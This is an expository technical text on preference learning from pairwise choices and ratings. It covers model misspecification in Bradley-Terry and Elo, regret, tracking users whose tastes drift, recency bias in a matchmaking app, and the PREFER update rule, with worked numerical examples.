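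Tastes can also depend on combinations of features within one option. Suppose a user likes worked examples in long answers but finds them distracting in short ones. Short answers without examples and long answers with examples have utility 2, and the other two kinds have utility 0. This user has an ordinary utility function and no cycles, but if the system shows all six possible pairs equally often, the best weights on length and examples are both zero. Adding examples helps in some pairs and hurts equally in as many others, and so does adding length. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although in four of the six the user picks the better answer 88% of the time.

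Adding the product of the two features as a third feature solves the problem. Let e be 1 if the answer has examples and l be 1 if it is long, with each 0 otherwise. The utility is then 2 − 2e − 2l + 4el, so the vector (−2, −2, 4) on e, l and el reproduces every choice probability. But twenty features have 190 such products, far too many to estimate from a few dozen choices without strong shrinkage.

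### What the estimate converges to

If no vector is right, the estimate still converges to something. Let p* be the user's actual probability of picking the first option in some pair, and p the model's. The expected log loss on that pair splits into two parts:

−p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

H(p*) is the loss from predicting the actual probability p*, and it does not depend on θ. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting p instead. It is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses this split to describe the limit in general. With unlimited data, the fit minimizes the average divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

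If the pairs keep coming from the same source, refitting converges to this vector, and so do gradient updates with suitably decreasing step sizes. At this vector, (p* − p)x averages to zero over the pairs shown, so the prediction errors cancel overall, but the prediction for any particular pair can still be wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items. They distorted choice probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model so that no scores fit exactly but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, so the fit approached the predicted limit. The average error in the choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 without the distortion.

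The choice of pairs affects how fast the estimate converges and, if the model is wrong, what it converges to. If the model is right, the limit is the same for any set of pairs that covers every direction. In an example from Xing, replies A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but how sharply the user chooses between two replies depends on how easy the difference is to see. B and C might state conflicting figures, which makes C's error obvious, while A explains the method without giving a figure. Let the sharpness be 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. Multiplying by the utility differences gives log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so the user picks the better reply 60%, 60% and 88% of the time.

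The table gives the best-fitting score for each reply, with C fixed at zero.

| Pairs shown equally often | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C and B–C | 0.98 | 1.11 | 47% |
| A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% |
| A–C and B–C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 17% |

The majority is right in every pair, but the fit to all three pairs ranks B above A. B's large, obvious win over C raises its score, and a single number per reply cannot represent that the win was merely easy to see. Dropping the comparison between A and C restores the right order, while dropping the one between A and B makes the error much worse.

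*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a similar example with five players who have a clear order of strength. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the schedule never pairs them. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time, while player 2 loses almost every game to the strongest player and beats the fourth-strongest 70% of the time. With unlimited data, the fit gives player 3 a rating of 4.60 and player 2 a rating of 0.89. With 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for the two ratings are far apart, so the usual error estimate doesn't show that the order is wrong.

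A preference learner often chooses which pairs to show the user. If no fixed vector fits the user, the vector it learns depends partly on how it chooses those pairs. A rule that favours close pairs and one that favours varied pairs can lead to different vectors for the same user, however long both run. The designer should therefore fit θ on pairs like those for which the system will later need to predict choices, or give such pairs more weight.

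### Why Elo predicts well with the wrong model

Tang and colleagues tested whether real comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths. They used data from six online or professional games (chess, Go, Scrabble, StarCraft, tennis and the board game Renju), match-ups between decks in the card game Hearthstone, and votes from Chatbot Arena. They fitted ratings to a random half of each data set, then added the two players' ratings as extra features when fitting the other half. If the model were right, these features would not improve the fit beyond chance.

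The test rejected the model on all eight data sets. The probability of such a result by chance was about 0.001 for Chatbot Arena and below 0.0001 for the rest. For Arena and Hearthstone, the test rejected the model only after Tang and colleagues replaced the original features with ones from a model that allows cycles. Running a second test weakens the evidence for these two slightly, but it is still strong. A rejection also doesn't show that the model is far wrong, since nearly 13 million games of Go can reveal a tiny deviation. The model would also fail if players improved or declined, even without cycles.

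They then compared online methods by their average log loss in predicting the next game. Glicko and TrueSkill are similar to Elo but also track how uncertain each rating is. Elo2k gives each player two short vectors, which lets it represent cycles. The pairwise method records how often each player has beaten each of the others.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Best of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
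|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not run |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | not run |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

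One of the three simple methods has the lowest loss on every dataset except Hearthstone, which has only 27 decks and thousands of games per deck. Plain Elo has a slightly higher loss than Elo2k on Go and chess, and the difference on chess is less than 0.001.

Prediction regret explains the pattern, since by definition

total log loss = loss of the best fixed vector + prediction regret.

A richer model lowers the first term because its best version fits better, but raises the second because it has more to learn. With few games per player, the second term dominates. In simulations with 100,000 games between 1,000 players, Elo did well even though the results did not follow the Bradley-Terry model. With the same number of games between only 100 players, the richer methods had enough data to do better than Elo in some cases.

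The regret bound is too loose to prove this for most of the real data, so the simulations are better evidence for the explanation. The bound, R‖u‖√T, holds for Elo even when the model is wrong. For N players R is √2, and if every rating has size 1 then ‖u‖ is √N, so the bound on the regret per game is 1.41√(N/T). For the tennis data this is 0.28, which is much larger than any difference in the table. If every rating had size 5, the limit that Tang and colleagues observed, the bound would be 1.4, or twice the loss of a coin toss.

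The case for simple models is even stronger with a single user. Fifty answers and 20 features give 2.5 answers per weight, while the StarCraft data have about 19 games per rating. Adding all 190 pairwise products of features would probably make predictions worse, even for a user whose tastes depend on combinations of features.

### What low regret leaves open

A system can have low regret even when the best fixed vector predicts poorly. For the user with the 70% cycle, a system that always predicts 50% has zero regret but has learned nothing about the user, whose choices are quite predictable.

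Low regret also does not mean that the ranking is right. In the example with replies A, B and C, regret per answer can shrink to zero while the system keeps ranking B above A. Regret covers only the pairs that the system showed, so it gives no guarantee about new kinds of options, or about an option that the system builds to maximize its estimated utility.

If sharpness can differ between pairs, even exact choice probabilities don't reveal the true utilities. Xing proves that any utilities that agree with the majority choice in every pair can explain the same data. In the example, utilities of 10, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, with a sharpness of 0.044 for A against B and 0.04 for A against C. If the user may also have a separate bias for each pair, any utilities will fit, including ones that reverse the order. Only further assumptions or other kinds of evidence, such as response times,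 can narrow down the utilities.

### Users whose tastes drift

A fixed vector also fails when the user changes. The simplest model of change is a random walk, in which each weight of θ moves by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q between answers. Let h be the average curvature along one coordinate, and let e be the estimate's error there. For small errors, the constant-step update gives

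e ← (1 − ηh)e + noise − drift,

where the noise has variance η²h, as in the case without drift, and the drift has variance q. Once the error has settled, its variance v stays the same from one answer to the next:

v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²h + q.

Multiplying out and dropping the small term η²h²v leaves 2ηhv = η²h + q, so

v = η/2 + q/(2ηh).

The first term is the fluctuation from noisy answers, and the second is the lag behind the moving target. Larger steps increase the fluctuation and reduce the lag. Setting the derivative to zero, ½ − q/(2η²h) = 0, gives the best constant step, η = √(q/h). The two terms are then equal, and the variance v is also √(q/h). This two-part error is standard in signal processing, as in *A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost* (2013).

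Suppose each weight typically wanders by 0.1 over 100 answers, so q = 0.0001, and h = 0.2. The best step is then 0.022, and the error in each estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 weights, the estimate is typically about 0.67 away from θ, which is a third of the length of θ if that length is 2. A step twice too large or too small raises the error variance by only 25%, so a rough guess at q is enough. No step schedule removes the error, though, as one can for a fixed user. If the step shrinks towards zero, the lag grows without limit. The average of all past estimates describes the user as they were some time ago.

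The drift q is measured per answer, but people change over time. Someone who answers ten questions a month drifts 100 times as much per answer, in variance, as an equally changeable person who answers a thousand, so the best step for the first person is ten times as large. Some rating systems model time explicitly. Glicko stores an uncertainty for each rating, and *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes models of this kind with a parameter for how quickly skills change. Setting that parameter to zero gives the fixed Bradley-Terry model. For a preference vector, the equivalent is to add variance to every weight as time passes, so that the first answers after a long break move the estimate further.

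A steady trend is harder to follow than a random walk. If a weight rises by δ at every answer, the estimate lags by δ/(ηh), and the squared lag is proportional to 1/η² instead of 1/η. With δ = 0.001 and the same step of 0.022, the average squared error is 0.061, compared with 0.022 for the random walk. The best step rises to 0.046. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021), Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui prove a general bound with this 1/η² term, which holds for any drift with a limited average squared movement. When drift is slow compared with the noise, they also recommend starting with large steps and lowering them in stages to the best constant value. This schedule suits a new user, whose vector is unknown at first and changes slowly afterwards.

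Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, is a common way to speed up gradient descent. It is a poor choice here, since *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) finds it worse than steps without momentum at following a moving minimum.

More elaborate methods may do little better than a well-chosen constant step size. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) studies a single drifting number observed with Gaussian noise. Over a range of drift rates, the best constant step size has a worst-case error within a constant factor of the lowest that any method can achieve, even one that uses future observations. That factor could be large, and the theorem does not cover binary choices.

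The best step depends on the drift and noise levels, which a designer rarely knows. Khodadadian's remedy is to run several copies with different steps and weight them by their accuracy, but this requires extra unbiased observations of the target, which a preference learner doesn't have. To predict choices, the system can instead average the copies' predicted probabilities, weighting each copy by the probability it assigned to the whole sequence of past answers. With five copies starting from equal weights, the combination assigns that sequence at least a fifth of the probability that the best copy did, so its total log loss is at most log 5, or about 1.6, above the best copy's, however many answers there are.

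### Recency bias in matchmaking

A learner can also discard old answers by accident. Nguyen (2026), in *From Recency Bias to Stable Convergence*, studies a dating app where users accept or reject one profile at a time. Each profile has up to 60 lifestyle tags, and the system learns a weight for each tag. The original version rescaled the weight vector to length 1 after every swipe. The vector would otherwise have grown, and each new swipe would have turned it less. Rescaling gave every new swipe the same relative influence, so the influence of older swipes faded exponentially.

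According to the paper, a step of 0.5 reduces the starting vector's influence to about one millionth after 20 swipes, but its own calculation doesn't support this. Adding a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to one of length 1 gives a length of √1.25, so rescaling multiplies the old part by 1/√1.25 = 0.894. After 20 such swipes, 11% of it remains. The starting vector's influence still fades quickly, halving about every six swipes.

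Nguyen compared alternatives on simulated users with fixed tastes, flipping 20% of their answers. The first column of numbers gives the cosine between the estimate and the user's true vector after 20 swipes. The second gives the cosine between the estimates at the end of consecutive 32-swipe sessions.

| Method | Accuracy after 20 swipes | Stability between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale after every swipe | 0.626 | 0.738 |
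| No rescaling, smaller steps for profiles with more tags | 0.710 | 0.948 |
| Gradient descent with a constant step of 0.1 | 0.716 | 0.933 |
| Update and rescale once per session | 0.698 | 0.994 |

According to the abstract, the session method has the highest accuracy after 20 swipes, but in these results plain gradient descent is slightly more accurate. The session method updates every 32 swipes, so it has presumably not made its first update by then. Its advantages are stability and resistance to flipped answers. Because the simulated tastes never change, the experiment can show only the disadvantages of forgetting. A stability of 0.994 could be a drawback for a user who has just changed their mind.

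### PREFER

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) presents a learner for users whose preferences change. The system summarizes product reviews and learns which aspects of a product, such as durability or price, each user wants to read about. The preference vector has one positive weight per aspect, and the weights add up to 1. The user rates each summary between 0 and 1 instead of choosing between two options.

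The update is a form of mirror descent that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them:

1. Subtract a running average of the user's past ratings from the new rating to get f.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(ηfz), where z is the share of the selected reviews that concerns that aspect.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and raise any that have fallen below a fixed minimum.

Suppose two aspects each have weight 0.5, a summary is 80% about the first, and the rating is 0.3 above average. With η = 1, the multipliers are 1.27 and 1.06, and the new weights are 0.545 and 0.455. The minimum in step 3 matters for users whose preferences change, because multiplication raises a weight close to zero very slowly. The same kind of update would work for binary choices with (y − p)x in place of fz. But positive weights can't represent a dislike, and fixing their total prevents them from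 representing differences in sharpness between users.

Roy and colleagues prove a regret bound that compares the estimates with the user's changing preferences rather than with one fixed vector. The bound grows like √T times a term that includes the total distance the preferences have moved. If the preferences keep moving at a constant rate, that distance is proportional to T and the bound grows faster than T, so it guarantees nothing. If the user changes once and then settles, the regret per round shrinks, apart from a small term due to the minimum weight. Roy and colleagues note that the bound doesn't show how close the estimated weights are to the true ones.

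In a simulation, the user's interest shifted gradually from one aspect to another, and the estimates lagged behind. A version that always showed the best-scoring reviews recovered poorly, apparently because it kept showing the old aspect and learned little about the new one. Adding randomness to the selection helped. In a separate study, 61 people found the personalized summary more useful in 69.9% of comparisons, but those summaries were written for given scenarios, so the study didn't test the updates to the estimates.

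### Drift, noise or a missing feature?

Suppose a user prefers short replies at work and long ones at home, with gaps of 2 and −2 for the same pair. The user answers equally often in both places, but the system doesn't record the place. Overall, the user picks the short reply half the time, as an indifferent user would, or one who preferred short replies last year and prefers long ones now.

If the place varies at random from one answer to the next, this user's answers to the pair are statistically identical to coin tosses, so no analysis of them can distinguish a strong preference that depends on place from indifference. If the user instead spends months at a time in each place, the answers look like drift. Two answers from the same week agree 79% of the time, while answers from different places agree 21% of the time. Unlike with drift, the old preferences come back when the user returns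 to the office, but the system can detect this only if it has kept old answers, or at least old estimates.

When a user's preferences differ between work and home, recording the place lets one fixed vector fit both. The system can set c to 1 at work and −1 at home and add c times each entry of x as a new feature. This doubles the number of weights, so it is worth doing only if it improves predictions of the user's next answers. A system that treats the alternation as drift will instead raise its step size, and will have to relearn the user's preferences after every move between home and work.
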